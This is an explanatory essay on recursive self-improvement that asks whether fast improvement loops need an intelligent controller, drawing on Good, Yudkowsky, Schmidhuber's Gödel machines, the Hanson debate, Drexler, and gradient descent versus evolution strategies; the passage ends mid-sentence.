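# Recursive self-improvement without a sophisticated controller: how fast can optimisation loops progress?

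## What is a self-improvement loop, and what is its controller?

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which a system gets better at improving itself. In artificial intelligence, the phrase usually refers to AI systems that help to build, train or rewrite AI systems, including themselves. Many systems improve with nothing clever in charge. Evolution produced brains through copying errors and unequal survival, and modern neural networks get most of their abilities from an update rule that fits on one line. But many people who expect recursive self-improvement to be fast have pictured it being run by a machine that understands its own design, finds the weak points and fixes them. Whether fast self-improvement needs something clever in charge depends largely on what "in charge" and "fast self-improvement" mean, and writers on the subject have used the same terms for quite different things.

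### The loop and its parts

A self-improvement loop is any cycle that changes a system, tests the result and carries successful changes forward. For example, one program might edit another, shorter program that sorts lists of numbers. In each round, the editing program copies the sorting program and changes the copy, perhaps by swapping two lines or altering the list length below which the copy switches to a simpler method. It runs the old and new versions on the same thousand lists, checks that every list comes out in order, and times both. If the new version is correct and faster, the editing program saves it and starts the next round from there. Otherwise, it goes back to the old version.

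The part that comes up with candidate edits is the *proposer*. The *evaluator* is the test that decides whether an edit counts as an improvement, here the order check together with the stopwatch. (It needs both. A routine that handed every list back untouched would win on the stopwatch alone.) The *controller* is whatever decides which changes to try and what to do with the results, so it contains the proposer and also the rules for keeping a version and for choosing where to start next. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, a survey of self-improving AI agents, use the word "improver" for nearly the same thing. In slightly simplified notation, they write one round as

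Xₖ₊₁ = Iₖ(Xₖ; Φₖ)

where X is the thing undergoing change, Φ the feedback, I the improver and k the version number. The improver carries a version number too, which allows for the possibility that it changes along the way. Their improver includes the evaluator. "Controller" here leaves it out, because a crude controller can work with an excellent test and a brilliant controller with a bad one, and the two loops go wrong in different ways.

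The sorting loop stores only its current best version. Many loops instead keep an *archive* of earlier versions that they can return to or branch from. An archive can preserve edits that help only after further changes. For example, an edit that splits each list in two, sorts the halves and joins them clumsily may run slower than the original until a later edit fixes the joining. A loop that keeps only the best version would discard the first edit before it could be fixed. The same thing happens with AI agents that rewrite their own code. Liu and colleagues cite work on one such system, HGM, in which an agent's current score did not always match how productive its descendants turned out to be. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) describes how another, the Darwin Gödel Machine, keeps a diverse archive of agents so that promising changes can continue along several paths.

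In the example, the sorting routine is the *object level*, which gets improved, and the editing program is the *meta level*, which does the improving. The mathematician I. J. Good drew this distinction in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959). He counted an organisation as learning if it has an aim and, in the light of experience, modifies its procedure in a way that tends to improve it. He called improving the method for modifying the procedure "learning of type II". *Hyperagents* (2026) describes a recent descendant of the Darwin Gödel Machine. This system has a "task agent" at the object level and a "meta agent" at the meta level, both in a single editable program so that the meta agent can also rewrite itself.

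The "self" in self-improvement refers to the two levels together, since the sorting routine never changes its own code. Its outer boundary is partly a matter of choice. In the sceptical essay *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) asks what precisely the "self" is and points out that something has to generate the signal that a loop follows. In the sorting example, a person chose the thousand lists and set speed as the goal.

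### A scale of controllers

A controller need not be intelligent. In their survey of self-improvement in robots, *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026) allow the improver to be a person, a fixed rule, a search process or a learned component. Controllers can be ranked roughly by how much they can determine about a change before testing it.

Random mutation is the simplest controller. It changes characters in the sorting routine blindly, and only the test shows whether a change is an improvement. Most of the changed routines will not run.

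Gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, has more to go on. It applies to systems whose behaviour depends smoothly on a set of numbers. For each number it works out whether a small increase would raise or lower the error, and then it nudges all of them at once in the direction that lowers it. It has the slope of the ground underfoot and no map. (It has no use for the sorting routine as it stands, because there is no slope between one line of code and the next.)

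A more sophisticated controller is a trained model that suggests edits. A language model trained on many programs may replace the whole sorting routine with a faster known method in one step, which blind mutation would be very unlikely to do. The model doesn't need an accurate understanding of the system it edits, and it can be wrong quite often, as long as the test catches its errors.

The most sophisticated controller is a planner that understands its own design. It predicts what a change will do before running it, and it can plan a series of changes towards a distant goal. One example is the "seed AI" imagined by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, which is designed to understand and modify itself. A good human research team comes fairly close to this kind of controller.

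A controller high on this scale wastes fewer trials, which matters more when each trial uses more resources or is harder to undo. A software loop can test candidates in parallel with few resources, and can usually undo the bad ones. On a robot, as Luo and colleagues point out, every candidate takes time, resets and supervision and causes wear, and rolling back the software does not repair an object the robot has damaged. A revision to a robot therefore has to show a benefit within a few trials. Blind search is much more likely to be worthwhile in software than on a robot.

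A better proposer can help a loop make more progress. Anthropic gives each new Claude model some code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. The model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and repeats, which is the sorting loop with a language model as proposer. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3 times in May 2025 and Claude Mythos Preview about 52 times in April 2026; a skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach 4 times. The goal and the measure of success stayed the same, so the figures measure the gain from a better proposer. But Anthropic reports no run in which a simple search used the same computing power, so the figures don't show whether the loop needed a better proposer.

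How clever a controller is doesn't determine whether the loop can change it. A team of engineers may be very clever and entirely outside the loop. A random mutator has no intelligence, but the loop can improve it if the mutator stores the number of characters it alters per round and that number can also mutate.

### Progress, better improvement, acceleration

People who say that a system "improves itself" may mean that it makes progress, that it gets better at improving, or that it accelerates. Suppose that, in the sorting example, a hundred rounds halve the routine's running time. The system has made progress, but it has not become better at improving, because the editing program is unchanged. Nor is it likely to accelerate, since the easy edits are gone and the next hundred rounds will probably gain less.

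Now suppose the editing program also uses the sorting routine to rank its candidates, and that ranking takes one per cent of the time in each round. Halving the sorting time shortens every later round by half a per cent. The loop has become better at improving, but by too little to notice. Even instant sorting would allow only about one per cent more rounds per hour.

Acceleration requires more than exponential growth, which proceeds at a constant percentage rate. A loop accelerates when that rate rises as capability rises. In the purest case, hyperbolic growth, capability would reach infinity at a finite date. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), describes this as a theoretical possibility for AI that speeds up AI research, but adds that in finite natural systems frictions typically lower the growth rate long before then, producing an S-curve.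 If a company doubles its staff and chips while its models improve, a steepening curve may be due to the extra spending, so a test for acceleration has to hold such outside inputs fixed.

Experiments can test the claims separately. Luo and colleagues use a robot arm that keeps missing the same grasp. If someone corrects the grasp and the robot then succeeds, its behaviour has improved. If someone revises the rule for choosing which failed grasps need correction, the learning procedure may have improved. Testing this requires training two learners, one under each rule, from the same starting point and with the same resources. Showing that the improver has got better requires comparing how well it handles new failures with and without what it retained from earlier repairs. Luo and colleagues stress that evidence for one of these claims does not establish the next.

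Liu and colleagues report two studies that ran roughly this kind of comparison. In AIDE², one AI research agent repeatedly rewrote another, and the accepted rewrites accumulated while the rewriting agent stayed the same. The experimenters then tested one of the discovered agents against the original rewriter at the task of rewriting. Three fifty-step runs with each ended at scores of about 0.780 and 0.782, so the study showed progress but did not settle whether the loop had produced a better improver. In MetaRSI-v1, an updated improver and the old one started from the same system with matched budgets for continuing. The updated improver gained 7.2 points in the next stage and the old one gained 4.9; over five stages the totals were 26.2 and 20.7. The matched budgets left out the resources used to update the improver. Gains also shrank from stage to stage on both paths, so the loop slowed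 down even though it had become better at improving. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of the field by Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), similarly concludes that some systems have improved how they produce later updates in limited settings, but that no study has yet established reliably accelerating self-improvement.

### Good's argument

The most famous argument for a runaway loop comes from Good (1965). *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) lists it first in a chronological list of the field's terms. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design even better machines. Good concluded that there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.

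The argument concludes that progress will accelerate, but its premises support only a single step, from a machine that beats people at design to a better machine. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) notes that the argument assumes this step can be repeated. Even if it can, each step may be smaller than the last. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out that an explosion need not follow if ideas become harder to find or if part of the feedback loop becomes a bottleneck. The philosopher David Chalmers stated a premise that would help close the gap: increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. This is a factual claim about returns to intelligence, and it could well be false.

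The argument has another limit, which matters more for the question of controllers. If sound, it shows that an ultraintelligent designer is enough for an explosion, but not whether anything less would be enough. Good did have an opinion on this. In his 1959 lecture, he already describes a machine designing a better machine, followed by an "explosion". One reason he gives for thinking artificial brains feasible is that natural evolution is "extremely wasteful and blind", whereas people can control artificial selection intelligently.

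### What authors mean by recursive self-improvement

The term "recursive self-improvement" has no settled meaning. Yudkowsky popularised it from 2001 onwards, and Cunningham and colleagues think it plausible that he coined it. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises his sense of the term as improvement that expands the system's capacity to improve, not just its performance on tasks. Two researchers at METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, found that people agree only that the term refers to feedback from a model's capabilities to improvements in models. Some people, including Elon Musk and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, apply it to any such feedback. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to cause faster-than-exponential growth. Anthropic reserves it for the case where an AI system can design and develop its own successor without human help.

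Whether recursive self-improvement already exists depends on the definition. Under the loosest one, it is as old as technology, since nearly every technology has contributed to its own improvement. Under Anthropic's, it had not happened by June 2026: "We are not there yet." Jack Clark, who co-wrote Anthropic's statement, distinguished that same month between a "maximalist" version, in which a system autonomously designs its successor, and a "prosaic" one, in which the productivity of AI laboratories starts to compound.

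Authors also disagree about what has to do the rewriting. A forum post, *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?*, separates an "easy" kind, in which AI researchers replace human ones and build other, better AI, from a "hard" kind, in which an AI alters its own workings beyond its numerical weights while keeping its memories and goals. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) allows the process to run through people, AI agents, automated tests and computing infrastructure together, rather than requiring a lone program to edit its own code. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) requires only that an AI system take part in modifying itself, keep the modifications and use the revised system for later work and improvement. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* even includes cases where the gains quickly fizzle out.

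From here on, *recursive self-improvement* means improvement that also makes the system better at producing later improvements. People may take part in it, and its gains may shrink or stop. *Self-sustaining acceleration* means growth whose rate rises as capability rises, with outside inputs such as staff and computing power held fixed. The exact mathematical condition comes later. *Fully autonomous recursive self-improvement* refers to Anthropic's stricter sense of the term. The first two definitions don't specify a controller, so a random mutator and a planner can both qualify if their loops produce the required improvement or growth.

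## Why was an intelligent designer thought necessary?

Early attempts gave people little reason to trust simple self-improvement loops. Self-improvement was on the agenda of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, the founding event of AI research. *Self-improving AI* (Hall, 2007) reports that attempts to build a system that could keep improving itself then failed consistently for half a century, and that the belief that one could work became known as the "bootstrap fallacy". Yudkowsky thought such a loop could work, but only if it already contained something intelligent.

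### Changes that have to come together

In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), Yudkowsky describes a mind as a large set of specialised subsystems that depend on one another. In his view, no single method, such as a neural network or an evolutionary algorithm, amounts to general intelligence. Improving a mind will therefore sometimes mean changing several subsystems together.

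Blind search handles such changes badly. Suppose the sorting routine from the previous section would run faster if it stored its numbers in a new format. The parts that read, compare and write the numbers must all switch together, because a partial switch breaks the routine. If a random edit has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of switching each part correctly, all three will switch together about once in a billion trials. If each switch helped on its own, the loop could make them one at a time, in about three thousand trials.

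Yudkowsky's example is the genetic code, in which 64 three-letter DNA "words" specify only 20 amino acids and a stop signal. Some words are therefore redundant and could in principle take on a new meaning. But a mutation that changed the meaning of one word would alter every protein whose gene uses it. Yudkowsky argues that this would be ruinous in a complex organism unless millions of other mutations corrected those genes at the same moment. A programmer facing the same problem would update every use before making the switch. He concludes that human planners routinely make coordinated changes that are impossible for evolution, which he calls design-and-test "where intelligence equals zero".

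*Seed AI* is his proposal for putting a designer inside the loop. It starts as a complete but crude mind, and whatever intelligence it has goes into building the rest. Programmers still have to produce that first mind: "We cannot rely on exponential bootstrapping from an unintelligent core." (Later usage is looser. LessWrong's *Seed AI* entry has the program start with "minimal intelligence" and work its way up.)

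Yudkowsky expects weak improvers to run out of improvements to make. An optimising compiler, which rewrites programs to make them run faster, applies a fixed set of tricks and stops when it has used them up. A system about as complex as a classical search algorithm can find more, but it needs exponentially more computing power for a linear improvement. A cleverer system can always find some worthwhile change, but only its programmers can introduce new kinds of change. At the last stage he describes, the system's own improvements make it clever enough to find possibilities that it could not find before. This was a forecast, made without measurements of how far a loop would get at each stage.

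### The protected meta level

Yudkowsky added an argument from history in *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion* (2008). Natural selection has produced cats and butterflies, but the cycle of mutation, reproduction and selection has hardly changed. Sex, cells and DNA are among the few products of evolution that altered how evolution works, and biologists divide the history of life by them. Science has transformed what people know, but the human brain is much the same as it was when farming began. Yudkowsky says both processes have a protected meta level, meaning that their products accumulate but rarely change whatever produces them.

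Even so, the products have improved at an accelerating rate, because one innovation opens the way to others. Yudkowsky expects something much faster from an AI that can rewrite itself down to the machine code, since every part of the improver would then be open to improvement. He compares the change to reinvesting the interest on a bond. If a bond pays interest at a rate m and the owner spends the interest, total earnings grow in a straight line:

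y = mt

If the owner buys more bonds with the interest, the holding grows in proportion to its size:

dy/dt = my, so y = eᵐᵗ (starting from y = 1)

The second equation describes feedback, and it holds equally well for an owner who has no idea how bonds work.

Intelligence was thought necessary because of a separate claim, Yudkowsky's, that a weak AI set to rewrite itself "does nothing", like a chimpanzee told to rewrite its own brain. But unlike the chimpanzee, a software loop can try a thousand altered copies of a program and go back to the old one whenever the new one is worse, so even a poor proposer will sometimes find an improvement. In the 2002 paper, Yudkowsky himself accepts that an early seed AI can improve small parts of itself if programmers supply clear measures of success, and that compilers can outdo people at low-level work because they are fast and never get bored. "Does little"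 would be a fairer description than "does nothing", and how little depends on the quality of the test and the time and computing power each trial takes.

Yudkowsky calls his historical comparison "mere analogic reasoning". It also doesn't distinguish between a meta level that is open to change and one that something intelligent is changing. His own example of sex shows that the first can occur without the second, since sexual reproduction changed how natural selection works and nobody designed it.

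### A machine that rewrites itself only after a proof

A system that can rewrite every part of itself can damage the part that would detect the damage. In *Gödel Machines* (2003), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a strict safeguard that lets the machine rewrite itself only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile.

The machine starts with two programs. One deals with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The other searches for proofs, using axioms that describe the hardware, the starting software, the environment (perhaps only in probabilities) and the machine's goal. The goal takes the form of a utility function, typically the total reward that the machine can expect over the rest of its life:

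u(s, Env) = E[r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T) | s, Env]

Here s is the state of the machine, Env the state of the environment, r(t) the reward at time t, and T the end of the machine's life. The proof searcher produces candidate rewrites along with attempted proofs. It looks for a proof that

u(rewrite now) > u(carry on unchanged)

When it finds one, the machine carries out the rewrite, which may replace any of the software, including the proof searcher.

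"Carry on unchanged" includes continuing to search, and therefore any better rewrite that the search would find later. So the proof shows that rewriting now is better than waiting. This is what Schmidhuber means when he calls such a rewrite globally optimal, given the utility function and consistent axioms. The proof must also account for how the rewrite will affect all later rewrites, so, he says, the machine needs no separate level for improving its improver.

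The Gödel machine starts with a crude proposer rather than an intelligent designer, and all its initial sophistication is in the evaluator. The proposer tries out proof-writing programs mechanically and gives each a share of the running time that depends on a preset probability, usually higher for shorter programs. A program with probability P may take on the order of 1/P times as long to find as it would take to run. If the programming language has ten instructions, for example, a program of twenty instructions might have a probability of 10⁻²⁰, so finding it could take about a hundred billion billion times as long as running it. The machine has to start with this searcher, though Schmidhuber hopes it will eventually find a provably better one.

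The need for proof is a larger obstacle to practical use. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, any consistent formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Schmidhuber accepts that his machine must therefore ignore some real improvements, along with any whose benefit it can't prove in the time and memory it has. His examples of easy proofs are modest, such as showing that doubling a subroutine's speed is worthwhile when the change takes almost no resources. Most improvements in practical AI are harder to prove. A researcher who changes how fast a network learns keeps the change because it helped in a test. Proving that it will raise expected reward over the system's whole life would require axioms describing the data and tasks the system will meet. A better theorem prover would speed up the search for a proof, but it would not supply those axioms.

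Schmidhuber's earlier, practical systems relied on evidence rather than proof. They modified themselves, periodically checked whether reward had since come in faster, and undid changes that failed this check. He reports that they solved a complex task, although he considers the Gödel machine far more powerful in theory. The Darwin Gödel Machine also replaces proof with tests. Such loops sometimes keep a bad change, but they can use improvements that nobody knows how to prove.

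### One system's insight against many people's

The economist Robin Hanson debated Yudkowsky in a series of blog posts, mostly from 2008, collected as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). ("Foom" is their word for very rapid self-improvement by an AI.) Hanson mainly doubts what he calls a local explosion. In a passage Luke Muehlhauser quotes in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (2016), this begins when one AI system and a small team, with resources that are tiny on a global scale, find a big innovation in AI software.

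Hanson's test case is the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who argued in 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools, then use those to build still better ones. His team publicly demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, many years before most people used them. But the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Its tools do not seem to have made the team radically productive, even at improving tools. Hanson's explanation is that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

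Hanson likewise argues that an AI able to change its own meta level may still lack the wisdom to do so usefully. He also doubts that meta-level changes explain the great speed-ups in history. He attributes farming to accumulated knowledge of plants and animals, and industry to networks of specialists, whereas Yudkowsky had emphasised writing and science.

Yudkowsky replied that he had never claimed that only meta-level changes matter. "You can even get exponential acceleration without anything meta", he wrote, if each discovery creates more opportunities for further discoveries. (Exponential growth isn't acceleration in the sense used here, but it can still be very fast.) He argued that recursion would add a great deal to this. He thought Engelbart's team had failed where human brains had succeeded because so little of what it produced fed back into its ability to produce more.

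Engelbart's team is only one case, and its tools could not do research. An AI that can do research might supply the thousands of small insights itself, by running many copies on many problems. This would weaken Hanson's argument against a local explosion, but it would not require a designer that understands itself, because the speed would come from many ordinary improvements. Hanson's argument also does not count against rapid progress spread across many firms. If he is right that most progress comes from many small gains, a controller that tests many modest changes may do better than one that looks for a single deep insight.

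### Recursion without a self-improving agent

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, separates recursive improvement from the idea of a machine improving itself. In a 2018 talk at EA Global, he described AI research as "a bunch of tasks to automate". One system might write training code, another produce data, and a third score the results. Better systems then do these tasks better in the next round, and no system has to modify itself. Drexler still thinks this could lead to an intelligence explosion and considers it the most direct route to one.

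In a review of the report four years later, Drexler writes that self-transforming agents have "no natural role in recursive improvement". He points to language models that generate training data for other models, and to training methods in which a model's feedback replaces some human feedback. But he had not expected language models to develop as they did. The forum post *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* criticises his report for neglecting foundation models, which developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. According to the post, the report gave the impression that each task would have a separate model trained from scratch. Drexler concedes that language models show how one system can perform many functions, and that general agents may be easier to build than he had thought.

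Drexler's central point holds even if a single general model does all the research tasks, because that model could train a better successor without redesigning itself. But while his account does without a unified agent, it still requires intelligence. A group of services that could automate AI research, with people guiding it, would be a very capable controller.

Deep learning also fits badly with the picture of a mind editing its own source code. Programmers would write a seed AI in parts with known purposes, whereas a neural network is the result of a search. Training adjusts billions or even trillions of numbers until the network performs well, and no one knows what most of them do. The network itself would have great difficulty inspecting them, finding a badly designed component and replacing it with a better one. According to the Alignment Forum's wiki entry on recursive self-improvement,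 self-improvement is likely to be harder for neural networks than for systems designed for it. If redesign by inspection is impractical, each round of the loop may mean training a successor, which would cost tens of millions to billions of dollars and take much longer than editing a file.

This argument still leaves a lot of room for self-improvement. The trained numbers are like a compiled program, and the readable source code is in the programs that define the network, collect its data and train it. An AI can improve these programs without understanding the numbers they produce. The speedups in training code that Anthropic measured are improvements of this kind. An AI can also rewrite its *scaffold*, the code, prompts and tools that turn a language model into an agent, without retraining the model. A scaffold change may take only a few minutes to test. A new network design may need a full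 training run to show whether it works at scale, in which case training limits the speed of the loop, however clever the system proposing the designs is.

### Any rapid gain, or only the fastest?

The case for a planner is most convincing where a redesign does harm until all its parts are in place. Even there, Yudkowsky mostly compares two extremes, blind mutation and a mind that understands its own design. Controllers between these extremes can overcome some of the same obstacles. A language model can switch all three parts of the sorting routine to the new format in one edit, and it can do this without understanding its own design, as long as it understands the routine. An archive can keep a half-finished redesign until a later change completes it. Gradient descent can adjust every number in a network at once, although each adjustment has to look like an improvement from the network's current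 state.

The history of AI since 2002 also counts against the claim that the core must be intelligent from the start. Yudkowsky placed neural networks among the standalone tools that might help to build a mind but could not replace one. Gradient descent has no understanding of what it is building, yet it has since turned networks that began as random numbers into systems that write and test code, including code for training other networks. People chose the designs and the data, so a simple controller did not run the whole process.

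Yudkowsky did not claim that a planner was strictly necessary. In the 2002 paper he recommended aiming for general intelligence first, as the best way to start a chain of self-improvements, but added that this "might not be required", because evolution had managed without it, though very slowly. In a 2006 mailing-list message he said that many of his opinions had changed since that paper, and in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) he treated the returns from reinvesting intelligence in itself as open questions.

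So his argument gives a reason to expect the most extreme speeds from a planner that can redesign every part of itself, since each improvement could make the next one easier to find, but it does not establish that rapid gains need a planner. Those speeds would still depend on the planner improving faster than the remaining problems get harder. To the objection that each further gain might take exponentially more work, Yudkowsky answers that human evolution shows no sign of this. Human evolution had no planner, so if his answer is right, it is as encouraging for simple controllers as for clever ones.

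## How much faster is gradient descent than random trial and error?

On large problems, gradient descent can be millions of times faster than random mutation, even though neither involves planning beyond the next step. The reason is easiest to see when the problem is getting closer to the bottom of a smooth, round bowl, which is simple enough to solve exactly.

On an ordinary bowl, two numbers fix a position, and the height above the bottom grows with the square of the distance from the centre. The same formula defines a bowl in any number of dimensions d:

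f(x) = ½(x₁² + x₂² + … + x_d²)

For a neural network, x would be the list of its adjustable numbers, or parameters, and f would be its error. Real error surfaces are much less regular than this, but most smooth surfaces look roughly like a bowl near a low point.

### Random steps

The random method takes a step in a random direction, keeps it if the new position is lower, and goes back otherwise. Researchers call this the (1+1) evolution strategy, because each round has one parent and one offspring. It is the same as the sorting loop, except that it changes a list of numbers instead of a program and minimises height instead of running time.

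In many dimensions, nearly all of a random step goes sideways. A step of length s spreads over d perpendicular directions, so typically only about s/√d of it lies along the line to the bottom, and half the time that part points the wrong way. In a million dimensions, the useful part is about a thousandth of the step. The sideways part moves the point further from the bottom. By Pythagoras, moving s sideways at a distance R from the bottom adds about s²/2R to the distance. Doubling the step therefore doubles the typical gain but quadruples this loss, and the loss outweighs the gain once s passes about 2R/√d. A useful step therefore can't be much longer than R/√d, and since only about 1/√d of that length is towards the bottom, progress is about R/d per trial.

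An exact calculation supplies the constant. Suppose each coordinate of the step is a random draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and let a = σd/R. For large d, according to Agapie (2022), in *Evolution Strategies under the 1/5 Success Rule*, the chance that a step helps is approximately

p = 1 − Φ(a/2)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The average trial, counting failures as zero, shortens the remaining distance by a fraction

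(1/d) × [ (a/√(2π)) e^(−a²/8) − (a²/2) p ]

The expression in square brackets is largest at a ≈ 1.22, where it equals 0.202 and p is about 27 per cent. Even at this best step size, nearly three trials in four fail. Halving the distance takes ln 2 ÷ (0.202/d), or about 3.4d trials, which is 3.4 million trials in a million dimensions.

This assumes that the steps get shorter as the search nears the bottom, since the best step size is proportional to the remaining distance. Steps that stay too long almost never help. If the search picks points uniformly at random from a ball centred on its current position, with a radius twice the distance to the bottom, the chance of improvement in d dimensions is 1 in 2ᵈ. In 100 dimensions, that is about one in 10³⁰. About half of very short steps succeed, but they make very little progress (Beyer and Schwefel, 2002).

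The search can't measure its distance from the bottom, but it can count its successes. In the 1960s the engineer Ingo Rechenberg proposed a rule that lengthens the steps if more than one in five has succeeded recently and shortens them if fewer have. Beyer and Schwefel trace the one-in-five figure to two test problems. The best success rate is about 27 per cent on the round bowl and 18.4 per cent in a sloping corridor with walls, and Rechenberg chose 20 per cent as a compromise. On the bowl, this rate still gives progress of 0.188/d per trial, 93 per cent of the maximum. Other researchers had the same idea independently, according to *Linear Convergence on Positively Homogeneous Functions* (2013). The rule lets the loop adjust its own proposer without any intelligence.

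### Following the slope

The gradient, written ∇f, is the list of the bowl's slopes, one for each of the d coordinates. Gradient descent moves all the coordinates at once, each against its slope:

x ← x − η∇f(x)

Here η is the step size, which the programmer chooses. On the round bowl, the slope for each coordinate equals the coordinate, so a single step with η = 1 lands exactly on the bottom, regardless of the number of dimensions.

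A round bowl makes the method look better than it usually is. Most bowls are stretched, with some directions much steeper than others:

f(x) = ½(λ₁x₁² + λ₂x₂² + … + λ_d x_d²)

The λs are the curvatures. Each step now multiplies coordinate i by 1 − ηλᵢ. The steepest direction limits the step size, because if η exceeds 2/λ_max the search overshoots the bottom by more each time. A step short enough for the steepest direction makes slow progress in the shallowest. The ratio between the largest and smallest curvature is the condition number, κ. With the best fixed step size, η = 2/(λ_max + λ_min), every step multiplies the distance by at most

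(κ − 1)/(κ + 1)

For κ = 100 this is 99/101, a reduction of about 2 per cent, so halving the distance takes at most 35 steps. The formula does not include the number of dimensions, so adding a billion directions does not change this limit, provided their curvatures lie within the same range.

Gradient descent would lose its advantage if finding the gradient took too much computation. Backpropagation, the standard method, gets all the slopes from one run forwards and one pass backwards, whereas nudging each parameter in turn and rerunning the network would take a million extra runs for a million parameters. Consider a simple network that multiplies each of a million inputs by its own weight and adds up the results to make a prediction. Its error is r², where r is the prediction minus the correct answer. Running it takes about a million multiplications. Raising one weight slightly changes the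 prediction in proportion to that weight's input, and changes the error by 2r times as much, so the slope for each weight is 2r times its input. The computer works out 2r once and multiplies it by each input, so finding all million slopes takes about another million multiplications. In a network with many layers, backpropagation starts at the last layer and works towards the first, reusing the results from each layer in the one before it.

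The saving is general. Nesterov (2011), in *Random gradient-free minimization of convex functions*, says that if a function is a sequence of differentiable operations, a program for its whole gradient takes at most four times as much computation as the program for the function itself. *An Accelerated Directional Derivative Method for Smooth Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2018) puts the extra computation at no more than five times. The drawback is the memory needed to store the intermediate results of the forward run.

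Even if each gradient descent step takes as much compute as five forward runs, 35 steps equal only 175 runs. In a million dimensions, random steps need 3.4 million runs, about 20,000 times as many, even on the easier, round bowl. In a billion dimensions, the ratio is about 20 million. In ten dimensions, random steps need only about 34 runs, and the choice of method would hardly matter.

### What any controller can learn from scores

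On the bowl, a cleverer controller could not make much better use of the same trials than the random evolution strategy does. A test that shows only whether a step helped yields at most one bit of information. In d dimensions, a ball has 2ᵈ times the volume of a ball half as wide, so locating the bottom to within half the present distance means telling apart at least 2ᵈ possibilities, which takes at least d yes-or-no results. The evolution strategy takes about 3.4d, so even a perfect planner restricted to such results could be at most about 3.4 times as fast.

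Exact heights give more information than yes-or-no results, but the number of trials needed still grows with d. Someone who knew that the bowl was perfectly round would need d + 1 heights to find its bottom, but only one gradient.

Similar results hold for a much wider class of problems. Nesterov studied methods that compare the scores of two nearby points, which gives the slope along one random direction, and then move along that direction. On convex problems, which have no separate valleys to get stuck in, he proved that such methods usually need at most d times as many steps as ordinary gradient methods. (He later published the work with Vladimir Spokoiny.)

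Duchi, Jordan and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization*, studied noisy scores, such as a network's error on a random sample of data. With two scores from each sample, the error after k steps is about √d times as large as with gradients. Since the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√k, reaching the same accuracy takes about d times as many steps. Both scores must come from the same sample, just as the sorting loop times its old and new versions on the same lists. They also proved that no method restricted to such scores can improve on this in the worst case by more than a constant or logarithmic factor.

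That limit applies to planners too. A planner can get round it only if it knows something about the problem that the scores don't contain, for instance from reading the system's code. Backpropagation also uses the system's inner workings, because it goes back through every operation that produced the score, but it does this mechanically and doesn't require any understanding of what the operations are for.

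### Random search on language models

Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, fine-tuned large language models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters by changing the parameters at random, although the results above suggest that such changes should be almost useless in models of this kind. Fine-tuning is further training that adapts a finished model to a task. In each round, they made 30 copies of the model, added random noise to every parameter of each copy, and scored the copies on the task. They then moved the original model's parameters by an average of the 30 noise patterns, weighted by score. Earlier evolution strategies had used 10,000 copies or more on networks with at most a few million parameters.

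The main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target, such as making 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. Qiu and colleagues compared their evolution strategy with PPO and GRPO, two standard forms of reinforcement learning, and allowed each method the same number of scored attempts. A Qwen model with 3 billion parameters started at 10.0 per cent accuracy. PPO raised it to 20.1 per cent, the better of two GRPO set-ups to 32.5, and the evolution strategy to 60.5. Averaged over seven models, the evolution strategy gained 36.4 percentage points, against 17.9 for PPO and 21.4 for the better GRPO set-up. The results were closer on mathematics problems, and Cognizant, the company behind the work, describes the method as competitive with reinforcement learning in *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2026).

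Reinforcement learning couldn't use gradient descent here as it was used on the bowl, because whether an expression equals 950 has no slope with respect to the model's parameters. Instead, PPO and GRPO have the model write many answers, score them, and then use backpropagation to make the better answers more likely. Both approaches therefore work by trial and error, but reinforcement learning tries out different answers while the evolution strategy tries out different parameters.

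It is still surprising that 30 copies are enough, and even fewer may do. Cho and Han (2026), in *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, used pairs of copies with opposite noise and found that two pairs could be enough. When each answer is marked only right or wrong, the two copies in a pair often tie, and a tie gives no direction to move in. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 16 questions at a time, about 19 per cent of pairs tied, so both pairs would tie in only about 4 per cent of rounds. Training with two pairs still collapsed until Cho and Han turned off a common rescaling step that gives tiny score differences the same weight as large ones. After that, the more capable models improved steadily. The smallest, with 0.5 billion parameters, improved on a question-sorting task but not on school mathematics, where it was too weak at the start.

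The most likely explanation is that few of the billions of dimensions matter. On the round bowl, a random step does harm in every sideways direction, because the surface curves upwards in all of them. On a stretched bowl, the harm depends on the curvature, and a move in a nearly flat direction does almost none. If the calculation for the round bowl is repeated for a stretched one, the number of dimensions gives way to an effective dimension:

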